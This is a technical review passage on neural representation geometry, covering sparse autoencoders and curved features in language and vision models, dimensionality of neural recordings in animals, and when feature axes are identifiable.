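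Replacing the activity in these six dimensions with the average for a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break. Deleting the six dimensions worsened predictions mainly where the next token was a line break, so the model seems to use the subspace mainly to predict line breaks.

The model detects that a line is nearly full by comparing the count with the line width, which lies on a similar curve. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, rotates one curve onto the other with a small offset, so the match is strongest when the count is just below the width. The rotation raises the cosine similarity of the best-matching points from about 0.25 to nearly 1. This would not work if the count were stored along a single direction. Linear maps can only stretch or shift values along that direction, and the product of two such counts keeps growing instead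 of peaking near the end of the line.

This is the best case for treating a curve as the unit, because one rotation explains what would otherwise be a long list of interactions between dictionary features. Gurnee and colleagues call these extra interactions a "complexity tax", but they do not reject dictionary features. They regard the two descriptions as equivalent where both exist, and they found the curve by following dictionary features after making little progress without them. Their geometric analysis also requires researchers to name and vary a quantity, which is easy for a character count and hard for most concepts.

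A simulation also connects the curve's shape to superposition. It confined 100 points to a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its nearest neighbours along a ring and repelled by the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve like the one in the model. The ripples are the same thing as interference between features packed into too few dimensions, so crowding can itself produce a curved representation.

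*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares different geometric representations of the character count as training targets. Models trained towards an idealised helix misplaced line breaks by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 8.4 for an evenly spaced line. Models trained directly on line breaking had an average error of 4.6 characters, so the helix is a somewhat better target than the line but leaves out much of what the task requires.

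### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

An SAE has a reason to cut a circle into pieces even if the network treats it as one object. Suppose $m$ atoms of length 1 point to evenly spaced positions on a circle of radius 1. Latents cannot be negative, so a point midway between two atoms needs both of them, with a total magnitude of

$$\frac{1}{\cos(\pi/m)}$$

This is 1.41 for four atoms, 1.05 for ten and 1.004 for 36. Finer divisions therefore keep lowering the sparsity penalty as long as there are latents to spare. Dorrell finds that in the limit of a very wide dictionary, the optimal solution gives every ray of data its own atom. The number of pieces then depends on the dictionary width the researchers chose.

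Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how SAEs represent manifolds, their term for curved, low-dimensional sets. An SAE could capture a curve with a small, fixed group of atoms that spans its subspace, or shatter it, with a separate atom for each stretch. In Llama 3.1 8B, five SAE designs fell between these two, a result they call dilution. Many partly redundant atoms shared each curve, and rebuilding it took far more atoms than its subspace has dimensions. For calendar years, some atoms responded to the decade and others to the last digit.

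The reconstruction still contains the curve, but no single latent shows it. Grouping latents to recover the curve is unreliable. Bhalla and colleagues could group the latents for days, colours and temperatures by which ones fire together, but not by the angles between their directions. The search by Engels and colleagues relied on angles, so it may have missed curved features.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that every SAE design assumes a particular geometry. It derives which activity vectors can turn on a latent in each design, and hence which concepts a single latent can match. One design, JumpReLU, is a ReLU that also sets small positive values to zero.

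| SAE design | Where a latent is active | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | Within a range of angles | Concepts differ in angle, and each has the same number of dimensions |

If vibration frequency lay along a line, for example, a ReLU latent could respond to all frequencies above some value, but not to only the third of six. In tests on synthetic data and on activity from real models, SAEs missed concepts that did not fit their assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues built a design, SpaDE, that recovers some of these concepts, and they doubt that any one design will suit every network. If they are right, finding thousands of single-direction latents is little evidence of whether the network's own features are one-dimensional, because the method can only return single-direction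 latents.

### Dictionaries whose atoms are subspaces

One response is to change the atom. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose block-sparse featurizers, which write the activity as

$$x \approx \sum_{g \in S} W_g\, z_g$$

Here $S$ is the small set of active blocks, $W_g$ contains the $b$ directions that span block $g$, and $z_g$ is a list of $b$ numbers. With $b = 1$, the method is close to an ordinary SAE. Two of its three versions keep the $k$ blocks with the longest $z_g$ and set the others to zero. The length of $z_g$ measures how strongly a concept is present, and its direction within the block shows which form the concept takes, such as a particular day or orientation. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which applies the method to robot control, explains that the numbers in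 a block have to switch on together because the block would split into ordinary features if the method could select them one by one.

A version of this idea appeared in neuroscience long before SAEs. Fel and colleagues point to independent subspace analysis, which in 2000 learned small subspaces from natural images and reproduced a property of cells in the visual cortex.

On synthetic sums of lines and curved sets, a block recovered 93–97% of the variance of its matching feature, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. These data follow the new method's assumptions, so the result mainly confirms that the method works when they hold. On DINOv3, a vision model with unknown features, Fel and colleagues counted the bits needed to describe the activity to a fixed accuracy. Blocks need fewer bits for labels because one label covers several directions. Naming 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes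 about 78 bits, whereas naming 30 active atoms out of 3,000 takes about 239. However, each block has more coordinates to record, which adds bits. The total was lowest with two to four dimensions per block, and blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

They also revisited a well-known set of units in InceptionV1, an older vision model, that detect curved lines at different orientations. Each unit and each SAE latent responds to only a narrow range of orientations, while a single block covered the full circle of orientations.

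In an independent test, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) built synthetic data from 64 lines and 64 curved sets. Blocks recovered 77% of the variance, while a comparable SAE recovered 36%, or up to 65% after grouping its latents. But some features still split across two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. Blocks of fixed size also merged unrelated features, with up to three lines sharing one block, and every attempt to train a mixture of block sizes failed. In two vision models, most features spread over several blocks. A modified selection rule reduced the splitting in the synthetic data.

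Blocks would not solve the problem in Bushnaq's example either. A 50-dimensional block could hold the animals' subspace, but like the subspace model, it would not list the animals. Three dimensions per concept may also be specific to vision. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, link this number to the three-dimensional scenes that images depict, and they do not expect block sparsity to be the right assumption everywhere.

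### What would count against this view

Bushnaq suggests starting from the weights, splitting them into simple circuits and noting which directions each circuit reads and writes. His argument would be much weaker if, in trained models, the values read by all circuits added up to the activity itself rather than to twice the activity. One dictionary could then work for every circuit, even if current SAEs fail to find it.

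The tests on weekdays could be repeated on other curved features. If ages, colours and temperatures also form separate clusters with nothing meaningful between them, atoms plus a record of their order would be enough. Researchers could also delete the plane of a circle without changing the rest of the activity. If the model could still do calendar arithmetic, it would not need the circle, which would fit the explanation based on correlated features. The character count is harder to explain away, because any rival account has to reproduce the rotation's effect.

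The case for subspaces as atoms would weaken if the shortest description of a language model's activity used one-dimensional blocks. It would weaken further if single latents, using the same number of bits, predicted the effects of interventions as well as whole blocks did.

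## Does dimension grow as tasks and stimuli become richer?

If a narrow task hides most of a population's features, a richer task should reveal them as additional dimensions. The reconciling view depends on this prediction more than on any other. Tests of it must account for how many neurons are recorded, how smoothly their activity changes and how dimensions are counted, since these also affect the measured dimension.

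### How many dimensions a task allows

In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) collected results from 20 experiments on monkeys, rodents and insects. At most 12 dimensions captured a large part of the variance, even in recordings of several hundred neurons. They asked whether the brain or the task kept this number low.

Their measure of dimension is the participation ratio. If $v_n$ is the variance along the $n$th principal component, it equals

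$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_n v_n\right)^2}{\sum_n v_n^2}$$

Ten components with equal variance give a dimension of 10. If one component has 91% of the variance and nine others have 1% each, the dimension is about 1.2.

Suppose a monkey takes 600 ms to reach for a target, and the activity of its motor cortex takes about 126 ms to change appreciably. The activity can then turn in a new direction only a few times during the reach. Similar reaches also produce similar activity, so changing the angle of the reach adds only a few more possibilities. Gao and colleagues combine these limits into a quantity called neural task complexity:

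$$\mathrm{NTC} = \left(\frac{2}{\pi}\right)^{P/2} \prod_{p=1}^{P} \frac{L_p}{\ell_p}$$

Here P is the number of task parameters, $L_p$ is the range of parameter $p$, and $\ell_p$ is its correlation length, roughly how far the parameter must change before the activity looks different. They prove that D cannot exceed either this number or the number of recorded neurons.

They tested the theory on two monkeys that reached in eight directions. In one monkey, the correlation length for angle was 1.82 radians, or about 104 degrees, so

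$$\mathrm{NTC} = \frac{2}{\pi} \times \frac{600}{126} \times \frac{2\pi}{1.82} \approx 10.5$$

In one monkey, the measured dimension was 7.1, from 109 neurons. In the other, the bound was 8.6 and the measured dimension was 4.6, from 42 neurons.

How to read such numbers depends on which limit the dimension is close to:

- If it is close to the number of neurons but far below the task complexity, the experimenter should record more neurons.
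- If it is close to the task complexity but far below the number of neurons, only a richer task will add dimensions.
- If it is far below both, something in the circuit restricts the activity beyond the simplicity of the task and the smoothness of the response.

Gao and colleagues describe the dimension of their recordings as close to the task complexity, but in one monkey it was only 53% of the bound. Their further tests are more convincing. When they analysed shorter stretches of the reaches, the dimension fell roughly in proportion to the length of the stretch. It changed little when they discarded two thirds of the neurons in one monkey, or half in the other.

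A population's dimension can be lower than the bound. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit whose activity changes quickly but stays in a few dimensions because its connections amplify only a few directions. A random smooth surface, however, reaches the bound. Activity close to the bound is therefore not evidence of structure beyond smoothness, whether task variables or sparse features.

The name "task complexity" is also slightly misleading, because the correlation lengths come from the neurons. If the neurons had been tuned to angles half as wide, the bound for the same reaches would have doubled. Ganguli, one of the theory's developers, acknowledges in the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question* that dimension reflects the brain's encoding as well as the task. The bound can therefore be low because little varied in the task or because the neurons did not respond to much of what varied.

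For a richer task, reaching to every point on a sphere around the shoulder, Gao and colleagues use the theory to estimate an upper bound of about 25 dimensions, however many neurons one records. The estimate assumes that the correlation lengths stay the same and that the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones.

Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, point out that an animal performing a complex task may rarely return to the same state, so the experimenter cannot average over trials. They find that recovering a D-dimensional subspace from noisy responses near it requires roughly SNR × √(NT) > D, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, N is the number of neurons and T is the number of trials. A recording may therefore show no growth in dimension because it is too small or too noisy.

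### Natural images in the mouse visual cortex

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in awake mice looking at photographs. Each mouse saw all 2,800 images in the main set twice, for half a second each time. The repetition let the researchers separate variance caused by the images from variance that differed between showings.

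The variance of the $n$th principal component fell approximately as $1/n$, with a fitted exponent of about 1.04. This pattern in the neurons persisted after the researchers removed the correlations between pixels, so it was not simply a result of the power law in natural images.

With such a slow decay, the dimension depends heavily on the measure used. If the variances of 2,800 components follow $1/n$ exactly, the participation ratio is only 44, but it takes about 1,200 components to capture 90% of the variance. People could therefore use the same data to describe this population as moderately low-dimensional or very high-dimensional.

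Stringer and colleagues also derived how fast the variance must decay. If the stimuli vary along $d$ dimensions and the response is smooth, the exponent must be at least about $1 + 2/d$. If the variance decayed more slowly, tiny changes in the image would dominate the activity. The following shares come from applying the limiting exponents to 2,800 components.

| Stimulus set | $d$ | Limiting exponent | Variance in the first ten components |
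|---|---|---|---|
| Full natural images | Very large | About 1 | 34% |
| Images reduced to eight dimensions | 8 | 1.25 | 59% |
| Images reduced to four dimensions | 4 | 1.5 | 78% |
| Gratings that differ only in direction | 1 | 3 | 99.6% |

In the recordings, the variance did decay faster when the stimulus set had fewer dimensions. This is good evidence that richer stimuli bring out more dimensions, because the brain area and recording method stayed the same and only the stimuli changed. The result does not favour sparse features in particular, because the limit applies to any smooth response.

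Researchers still disagree about how much variance the later components hold. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) reports that a broken power law, with one exponent for the early components and another for the late ones, fits the mouse data better. The late components decay faster than Stringer and colleagues estimated, which makes the representation substantially lower-dimensional. In the human visual cortex, *Universal scale-free representations* (2024) finds a power law with no apparent upper limit on dimension. Aligning the activity of different people showed that they share many of the low-variance dimensions, which are therefore unlikely to be just noise.

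Stimuli are hard to rank by richness. *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* compares three films by the number of dimensions needed to explain 90% of the variance in their pixels: 24 for gratings, 64 for natural scenes and 459 for white noise. White noise is by far the richest by this measure, though it shows no objects or scenes. A fair test of the reconciling view has to vary things that the brain area distinguishes, and researchers may not know in advance what those things are.

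### One direction of force, many subspaces

Motor cortex allows a sharper test because an experimenter can measure the output and keep it simple. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) trained two macaques to play a version of Pac-Man by pushing on a fixed handle. Pushing harder raised the icon, which the monkey had to keep on a path of dots. The paths required 12 force profiles for one monkey and 11 for the other, including constant forces, slow and fast ramps, sine waves of several frequencies, and a chirp (a wave whose frequency rises).

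Capturing 90% of the variance in neural activity took more than 75 principal components in each monkey, from recordings of 1,257 and 864 neurons. Estimates for reaching tasks are often around 10 to 12. All the forces in this task pointed in the same direction, so a description in terms of output would need little more than the force and its rate of change. Recordings of motor units, each of which reflects the spikes of one neuron in the spinal cord, needed only four components.

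The length of the task explains some of the difference from reaching. With the average correlation time from the reaching data, 136 ms, a single four-second profile allows about 23 dimensions, and 12 unrelated profiles would allow roughly 280. However, motor unit activity stayed in a few dimensions across the same profiles, so a long and varied task does not by itself make activity high-dimensional.

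Different profiles used different parts of the space. Amematsro and colleagues measured the overlap between the subspaces of two groups of profiles on a scale from 0 to 1. In both monkeys, the overlap was 0.81 between the slow sine wave and the slow ramps, but only 0.36 and 0.44 between the fast sine waves and the slow ramps. For the motor units, every overlap was above 0.75.

A sparse decomposition of the recordings found about 26 components in one monkey and 24 in the other. Each force profile engaged about seven of them on average, and the rest were nearly silent. Profiles shared components where their forces changed in similar ways. The slow sine wave engaged the components for slowly rising force and then those for slowly falling force, and the matching ramps engaged the same components. The chirp engaged the components for medium-frequency waves and then those for high-frequency waves.

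A linear readout explained 99% and 96% of the variance in force, but the readout direction captured at most 13% and 7% of the variance in the neurons' activity. An experimenter who fitted a subspace for "force" would therefore have found a useful direction but missed most of the neurons' activity. The readout used different components at different moments, and removing the components for slowly rising force impaired it mainly where force rose slowly.

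The researchers then trained the monkeys on an inverted game, in which pushing harder moved the icon down. The forces closely matched those in the original game, but the neural activity shifted to a different location and partly different dimensions while keeping almost the same shape. With one monkey, they also gradually changed the game until it took 67% more force to produce the same movement of the icon. This changed the activity much less than the inverted game did, so a change in control strategy mattered more than a larger change in force.

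These results partly fit the reconciling view. More varied behaviour revealed sparse components that a narrower task could have missed, and complex profiles reused components from simpler ones. But around 25 components among roughly 1,000 neurons is far from an overcomplete dictionary, which would have more components than neurons. Amematsro and colleagues say there may be more components than they could resolve, but nothing in the data requires that many.

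### Three tasks in the frontal eye field

Giving the same animals several tasks also makes an experiment richer. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* describes recordings from the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area involved in attention and eye movements. In two of the tasks, monkeys watched a cued location, one of four, and released a bar when it brightened. The cue appeared at the location itself in one task and near the centre of the screen in the other. In the third task, the monkeys remembered a location and then looked towards it.

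Before any cue appeared, task identity accounted for 90% of the variance in the dPCA. One component separated the memory task from the two attention tasks, and another separated the attention tasks from each other. Their directions were 88 degrees apart. Three tasks can give at most two dimensions at any moment, so this result doesn't show that the brain area's code for task identity is two-dimensional. An area with a separate sparse feature for every task the monkey knows would produce the same result.

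If the neurons coded location the same way in every task, the 12 combinations of task and location would span at most five dimensions at any moment, three for location and two for task. After the cue, location accounted for 52% of the variance and task for 26%, but their interaction accounted for another 20%. The interaction component with the most variance also distinguished all 12 combinations better than chance. Adding tasks therefore changed how the neurons represented location, as well as adding a representation of the task.

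The components are hard to name because the tasks differed in several ways. The memory task required an eye movement instead of a hand movement, lacked the landmarks that stayed on the screen in the other two, and always came last in the session. The researchers found no sign that the order of the two attention tasks or unstable recordings explained their results. Still, a component that seems to distinguish attention from memory could also reflect the difference between hand and eye movements, and separating these would take more tasks.

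### Many dimensions from a few quantities

Dimension can also grow without the population encoding more variables, because nonlinear neural responses can spread a few underlying variables across many linear dimensions.

*High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics* (Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurrent network in which the dimension of the activity can be calculated exactly. The input to every unit is a weighted sum of the same two quantities, which together trace out a circle. Each unit has a preferred angle on that circle and fires only when the current position is within 90 degrees of it.

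The inputs fill only two dimensions, but the firing is a different matter. Each unit's activity switches abruptly on and off as the position goes round, and writing such a square wave as a sum of smooth waves takes infinitely many of them. In a very large network, the principal components come in pairs with variances

$$\frac{4}{\pi^2},\ \frac{4}{9\pi^2},\ \frac{4}{25\pi^2},\ \ldots$$

as shares of the total. The leading pair has 81% of the variance, the next has 9% and the next 3.2%, and the list never ends. The participation ratio of this activity is exactly 3. A single angle therefore gives an intrinsic dimension of one, a participation ratio of three and an unlimited number of linear dimensions, without any noise.

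Grid cells are a milder example from the brain. These neurons in the rat entorhinal cortex fire at regularly spaced places as the animal moves around. *Dimensionality—neuroscience’s red herring?* (Perich, 2026) describes recordings in which the activity of hundreds of grid cells lay mostly in about six linear dimensions. Within those dimensions, the activity formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which needs only two coordinates.

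An idealised grid cell shows where the six dimensions could come from. Its firing pattern is the sum of three waves across the floor, at 60 degrees to one another. Different cells have the same pattern shifted by different amounts. Describing every shift of a wave takes a sine and a cosine, so three waves fill six dimensions. But the phases of two waves determine the phase of the third, so two phases are enough to locate any point. Because each phase repeats like an angle, the two together form a torus.

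Perich compares the torus to a paper crane, which takes up three dimensions but unfolds into a flat sheet. He concludes that reports of high and low dimension probably do not contradict each other, and warns against treating any one number as a summary of what a brain area computes. He also suspects that both embedding and intrinsic dimension will turn out to be higher than estimates from early laboratory tasks.

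In principle, measuring intrinsic dimension can separate curvature from real growth in dimension. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, estimate it from small neighbourhoods of the data, where a curved surface is nearly flat. They trained a recurrent network to respond in the direction of a stimulus. Counting significant principal components gave seven dimensions, whereas their method gave about 2.4, close to the two they expected from time within the trial and response angle. When they applied the method to data from one of Stringer and colleagues' mice, the responses to natural images remained high-dimensional.

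Schmutz and colleagues tested the same idea on new recordings from the mouse visual cortex. They trained a network to predict the activity of one set of neurons from that of another through a narrow middle layer. The network could predict each neuron's activity only by taking a weighted sum of that layer's outputs and applying a simple nonlinear function, so the layer's width estimates the number of underlying quantities. The table gives the width needed to predict 95% of the variance that the models could explain, next to the result for a purely linear model.

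| Recording | With the nonlinear step | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting gratings | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| No stimulus | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Natural images | 93.9 | 48.0 |

Allowing a nonlinear response removed more than half of the dimensions for gratings, as the rival explanation predicts, but did not reduce the number for natural images. The linear model has fewer dimensions for natural images only because it explained less of the activity. Natural images had about 17 times as many underlying quantities as gratings, so curvature alone does not explain why richer stimuli produce more dimensions.

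The figure for natural images could still be too high. Schmutz and colleagues had only a few thousand training examples per session, and they acknowledge that a better model might manage with fewer quantities. Their theory offers a rough check. For $d$ underlying quantities spread evenly over a sphere and randomly weighted neurons, they conjecture, with support from simulations, that the variance decays with exponent

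$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{2p+1}{d-1}$$

where $p$ is 0 for neurons that switch on abruptly and 1 for a ReLU. An exponent of 1.04 would then require 26 quantities with abrupt switching and 76 with a ReLU. The same decay is thus compatible with very different numbers of quantities, though not with just two or three. If the late components decay faster than the original power law, as the 2025 reanalysis found, the required number would be lower.

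### From dimensions to a number of features

In the shared equation, K feature directions can span at most K dimensions. If activity fills 75 dimensions, two directions, one for force and one for its rate of change, cannot fully describe it. The recordings from motor cortex and from mice viewing natural images therefore count against the idea that these areas always use the same few dimensions. They also support the reconciling view's claim that simple tasks made some populations look simpler than they are.

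But this minimum counts directions, which can outnumber the separate quantities a network represents. The solvable network tracks a single angle, yet fitting it with fixed directions would take an ever longer list of features. When a richer task raises the embedding dimension, one still has to show that the intrinsic dimension or the number of underlying quantities rises too. Schmutz and colleagues did this for visual cortex. Amematsro and colleagues did not estimate intrinsic dimension, so some of their 75 components may reflect curved paths that fewer quantities could describe.

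Dimension also sets no upper limit on the number of features. Five independent sparse features with equal variance, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, have the same combined variance in every direction of the plane. Two perpendicular features, each with 2.5 times the variance of one of those five, give the same principal components, participation ratio and rate of decay. A researcher who adds stimuli until the dimension stops rising will learn how many dimensions the space has, but could not tell from the variances whether it contains two features or five.

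The two cases differ only in how the points are spread. If the five features are active rarely enough, nearly all the active points lie along five rays from the origin, while two dense features can fill the plane evenly. Finding the features therefore requires information beyond the variances, such as labels for the task variables or an assumption that few features are active at once.

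## What fixes the axes: task labels, sparsity or limits on the neurons

Two lists of features can reproduce every activity vector in a recording exactly without having a single direction in common. Put the feature directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $W$ and the feature values in a list $z$, so that the shared equation becomes $x = Wz$. For any invertible K-by-K matrix $R$,

$$x = Wz = (WR^{-1})(Rz)$$

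The new values $Rz$ are mixtures of the old ones, and the new directions undo the mixing. Both descriptions have the same error on every input, so we cannot choose between them by collecting more data.

Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values 3 and 1, so $x$ is (3, 1). Rotating the directions by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Values of 2.83 and −1.41 along these directions also add up to (3, 1). This rotation changes only the features used to describe the activity, whereas the earlier one changed the units' responses.

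PCA determines one pair of axes if the variance is larger along some directions than others. If the two features are uncorrelated and equally variable, every rotated pair has the same variances. If they are also independent and normally distributed, no statistic of the activity can distinguish the original pair from a rotated one. The activity then determines only the plane, so a claim about a subspace needs fewer assumptions than a claim about the directions within it. Task labels, sparsity and limits on the units' activity can each select particular directions, though not always the same ones.

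### Labels fix the axes relative to the chosen variables

The directions that dPCA finds depend on which quantities the experimenter treats as separate variables.

Suppose an experimenter plays sounds to an animal's two ears. Let $l$ and $r$ be the loudness in the left and right ear, relative to their averages, with directions $w_l$ and $w_r$. Then

$$x = l\,w_l + r\,w_r = \frac{l+r}{2}(w_l + w_r) + \frac{l-r}{2}(w_l - w_r)$$

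An experimenter interested in each ear separately might use the four combinations of $l = \pm 1$ and $r = \pm 1$, and dPCA would return directions along $w_l$ and $w_r$. Another experimenter, interested in total loudness and in which side is louder, might use the four combinations of $l + r = \pm 1$ and $l - r = \pm 1$, and dPCA would return directions along $w_l + w_r$ and $w_l - w_r$. Both analyses would separate their variables perfectly in the same neurons, with no interaction left over.

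The angles between the directions change too. If $w_l$ and $w_r$ have equal lengths and are 60 degrees apart, the directions for the sum and the difference are at right angles. If $w_l$ and $w_r$ are perpendicular but one is three times as long as the other, the lines for the sum and the difference are only 37 degrees apart. The near-right angles that Kobak and colleagues measured therefore depend on the choice of labels as well as on the neurons.

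Relabelling can also change the result for a single recording. With two stimuli and two decisions, an experimenter can label each trial by its stimulus and decision, or by its stimulus and whether the two match (low with left, or high with right). Both labellings form a complete grid. In the nonlinear version of unit 3 from the invented data, the stimulus term is ±4, the decision term is ±1 and the interaction is ±3. Under the second labelling, the ±3 becomes the effect of "match" and the ±1 becomes the interaction. An experimenter could prefer the labels that leave the smallest interaction, here "match" over "decision". That rule would not settle the choice in the example of the two ears, because neither set of labels leaves any interaction.

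### Sparsity fixes the axes when only one sparse code fits

Sparsity distinguishes between axes that otherwise fit equally well, because mixtures of rarely active features are active more often than the features themselves. If only the first of two features is active, its values are (1, 0) on the original axes and (0.71, −0.71) after a 45-degree rotation. The rotated code has two nonzero values instead of one, and their absolute values sum to 1.41 instead of 1. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the original axes.

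A sparsity penalty can favour the wrong axes when the variables are nonzero on every trial. Suppose a stimulus and a decision each take the values −1 and 1 and have perpendicular directions of length 1. Every trial has two nonzero values with a total magnitude of 2 on the stimulus and decision axes, but only one nonzero value, of magnitude 1.41, on axes rotated by 45 degrees, so the penalty favours the rotated axes. dPCA would return the stimulus and the decision, whereas a sparse dictionary with four non-negative latents would return one atom for each combination of the two. Both would reconstruct the activity perfectly.

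Even if the true features are sparse, the activity must still determine which of them are active. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. The spark condition requires this number to be greater than 2k when at most k features are active on any input. If two different codes, each with at most k active features, gave the same activity, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero values, and the directions weighted by those values would sum to zero. This can't happen when any 2k directions are linearly independent, as the condition guarantees.

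Five directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon have a spark of 3, so the condition holds for one active feature but not for two. The first and third directions add up to 0.62 times the second, so when two features may be active at once, a value of 0.62 on the second feature gives the same vector as a value of 1 on each of its neighbours.

In N dimensions, any N + 1 directions include one that is a weighted sum of others, so the spark condition can hold for at most N/2 active features. Random directions reach this limit with probability 1. For a Gemma layer with 2,304 dimensions, the limit would be 1,152 active features, far more than the roughly 100 latents active in a typical SAE. The condition is therefore easy to meet, but it guarantees uniqueness only for noiseless activity. With noise, different sparse codes must also produce clearly different activity, and the earlier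 recovery bounds depend on this stricter requirement.

The condition also assumes that the dictionary is known. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) cites a 2015 result by Hillar and Sommer that extends uniqueness to sparse coding with an unknown dictionary. However, uniqueness does not guarantee that training will find the solution. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis of SAEs in which the optimal solution recovers the true features only when those features are extremely sparse.

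### How an energy cost can align features with units

Third, the network's own constraints may favour one set of axes. Biological neurons cannot fire at negative rates, and every spike uses energy. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) shows that these two constraints can push each unit towards representing a single feature.

Let unit $j$ have activity $x_j = b_j + \sum_i W_{ji} z_i$, where $b_j$ is its baseline. The features are independent, have variance $\sigma^2$ and range from $-a$ to $a$. To keep the activity from going negative, the baseline must cover the worst case, in which every feature pushes the unit down as far as it can. The baseline must therefore be at least $a\sum_i |W_{ji}|$. If every baseline is at this minimum and the population's total variance is fixed at $C$, the average energy (the sum of the squared activities)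 is

$$E = \left(1 + \frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\right) C + a^2 \sum_j \sum_{i \neq l} |W_{ji}|\,|W_{jl}|$$

Only the last term depends on how the features are distributed over the units. It is zero when each unit has at most one nonzero weight and positive otherwise.

Two features each take the values −1 and 1. If two units each carry a different feature, each unit's activity switches between 0 and 2, and the average energy of the pair is 4. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives each unit activities of 0, 1.41, 1.41 and 2.83 in the four conditions. The variance stays the same, but the average energy rises to 6.

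Whittington and colleagues also proved a version in which the network receives only mixtures of the features and has to predict those mixtures from its activity. They corrected this theorem after Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof. They found a nonlinear code that mixes the features and uses half the energy of the best linear one, so the result holds only if the activity is a linear function of the features.

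Their simulations extend the idea to networks the theorems do not cover. Small linear networks separated six features into different units, but mixed them again when the researchers removed any one of the constraints. Penalising non-sparse activity did not separate the features. In deep networks with nonlinear inputs, early layers mixed the features and later layers separated them. In a simulated navigation task, units for the animal's position and units for nearby objects formed separate groups if the objects moved between sessions. If the objects stayed in the same places, position and objects were no longer independent, and the position units shifted their firing towards the objects.

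The theory is a poor fit to the prefrontal recordings of Kobak and colleagues, because those neurons did not form specialised groups. Whittington and colleagues suggest that a heavily trained animal facing only a few types of trial may simply recognise each type, and so gain little from separating the variables. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the laboratory tasks with the clearest task variables are often of this kind. The theory also predicts little about the stream of activity between a transformer's layers, where units can freely take negative values.

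### When training recovers the features

The arguments so far assume that activity is a weighted sum of features, but a network could instead store them nonlinearly. Zhou and Klindt ask when training rules this out, and when the individual features can be recovered rather than only an unknown linear mixture of them.

In this setup, a network classifies inputs that are each an invertible nonlinear function of K features. The log ratio of any two labels' probabilities is a weighted sum of the features. The effective dimension, K′, is the number of independent weighted sums on which the labels depend. The network has N units and a linear readout that produces its label probabilities.

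If N is at least K′, the network can match the true probabilities exactly. The log-ratio of any two labels' probabilities is then both a weighted sum of the features and a weighted sum of the units' activities. These sums agree on every input only if the part of the activity that affects the readout is a linear function of the features. The rest of the activity can take any form, because the training objective does not depend on it.

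If N is smaller than K′, the network cannot match the probabilities exactly, and the best solution is generally nonlinear. Zhou and Klindt tested this with an effective dimension of 8 and between 2 and 10 units. Networks that could use nonlinear functions had lower error than linear ones when there were fewer than 8 units, for all three feature distributions tested. With 8 or more units, both kinds of network had almost no error.

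Getting from a linear mixture to individual features takes further conditions.

| | One feature per unit | Recovery by sparse coding |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Exactly as many as features (N = K = K′) | At least K′, which can be smaller than K |
| Features | Never negative; independent and exponentially distributed within each label | At most k active on any input |
| Further conditions | Non-negative activity; the lowest energy for a fixed variance within labels; equal entropy of the features for every label | The K′ weighted sums satisfy the spark condition |

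The theorem in the right-hand column allows more features than units, which earlier theorems of this kind did not. But the labels in this setting depend on only K′ weighted sums of the features, and the network needs only enough units for those sums. If a language model's predictions depended on more independent combinations of features than a layer has units, the nonlinear result would apply instead. The theorem therefore supports dictionary learning for superposition that arises because the task compresses the features, but it does not cover superposition caused by a shortage of units.

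In simulations with five features and five units, networks recovered the features up to a linear mixture under every condition. Without a penalty on large weights, they aligned features with single units only when the features were sparse and non-negative and the units could not go negative. Even then, alignment was slow, and only three of ten runs came close to it within a million updates. Adding the penalty raised this to ten of ten. With the penalty, even units that could go negative aligned well, with an average correlation of 0.97 between units and features. Flipping a feature's sign half the time, however, reduced the correlation to 0.05. In these simulations, keeping the features non-negative mattered more than keeping the units' activity non-negative, which is the constraint people usually have in mind for neurons.

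The simulation of sparse recovery had 16 features and 8 units. When the directions were given, sparse optimisation recovered the feature values almost perfectly with one, two or three features active, while an ordinary linear readout explained only about half of the variance. Dictionary learning, which also had to find the directions, reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with one feature active and did notably worse with two or three. The spark condition was met in all three cases, so a unique solution existed, but the algorithm did not fully recover it. The case with one active feature is close to the easiest for dictionary learning, because the activity lies along just 16 rays.

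Zhou and Klindt also looked for signs of recovery in real systems. If two systems have isolated the same features in single units, an easily interpretable unit in one should have a close match in the other. Across four vision models, units' interpretability correlated positively with the closeness of their best match in all 12 comparisons. The pattern was weaker in three language models. In the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques that had viewed the same 3,200 images, the correlation was 0.158 in one direction (p = 0.0986) and 0.135 in the other (p = 0.312).

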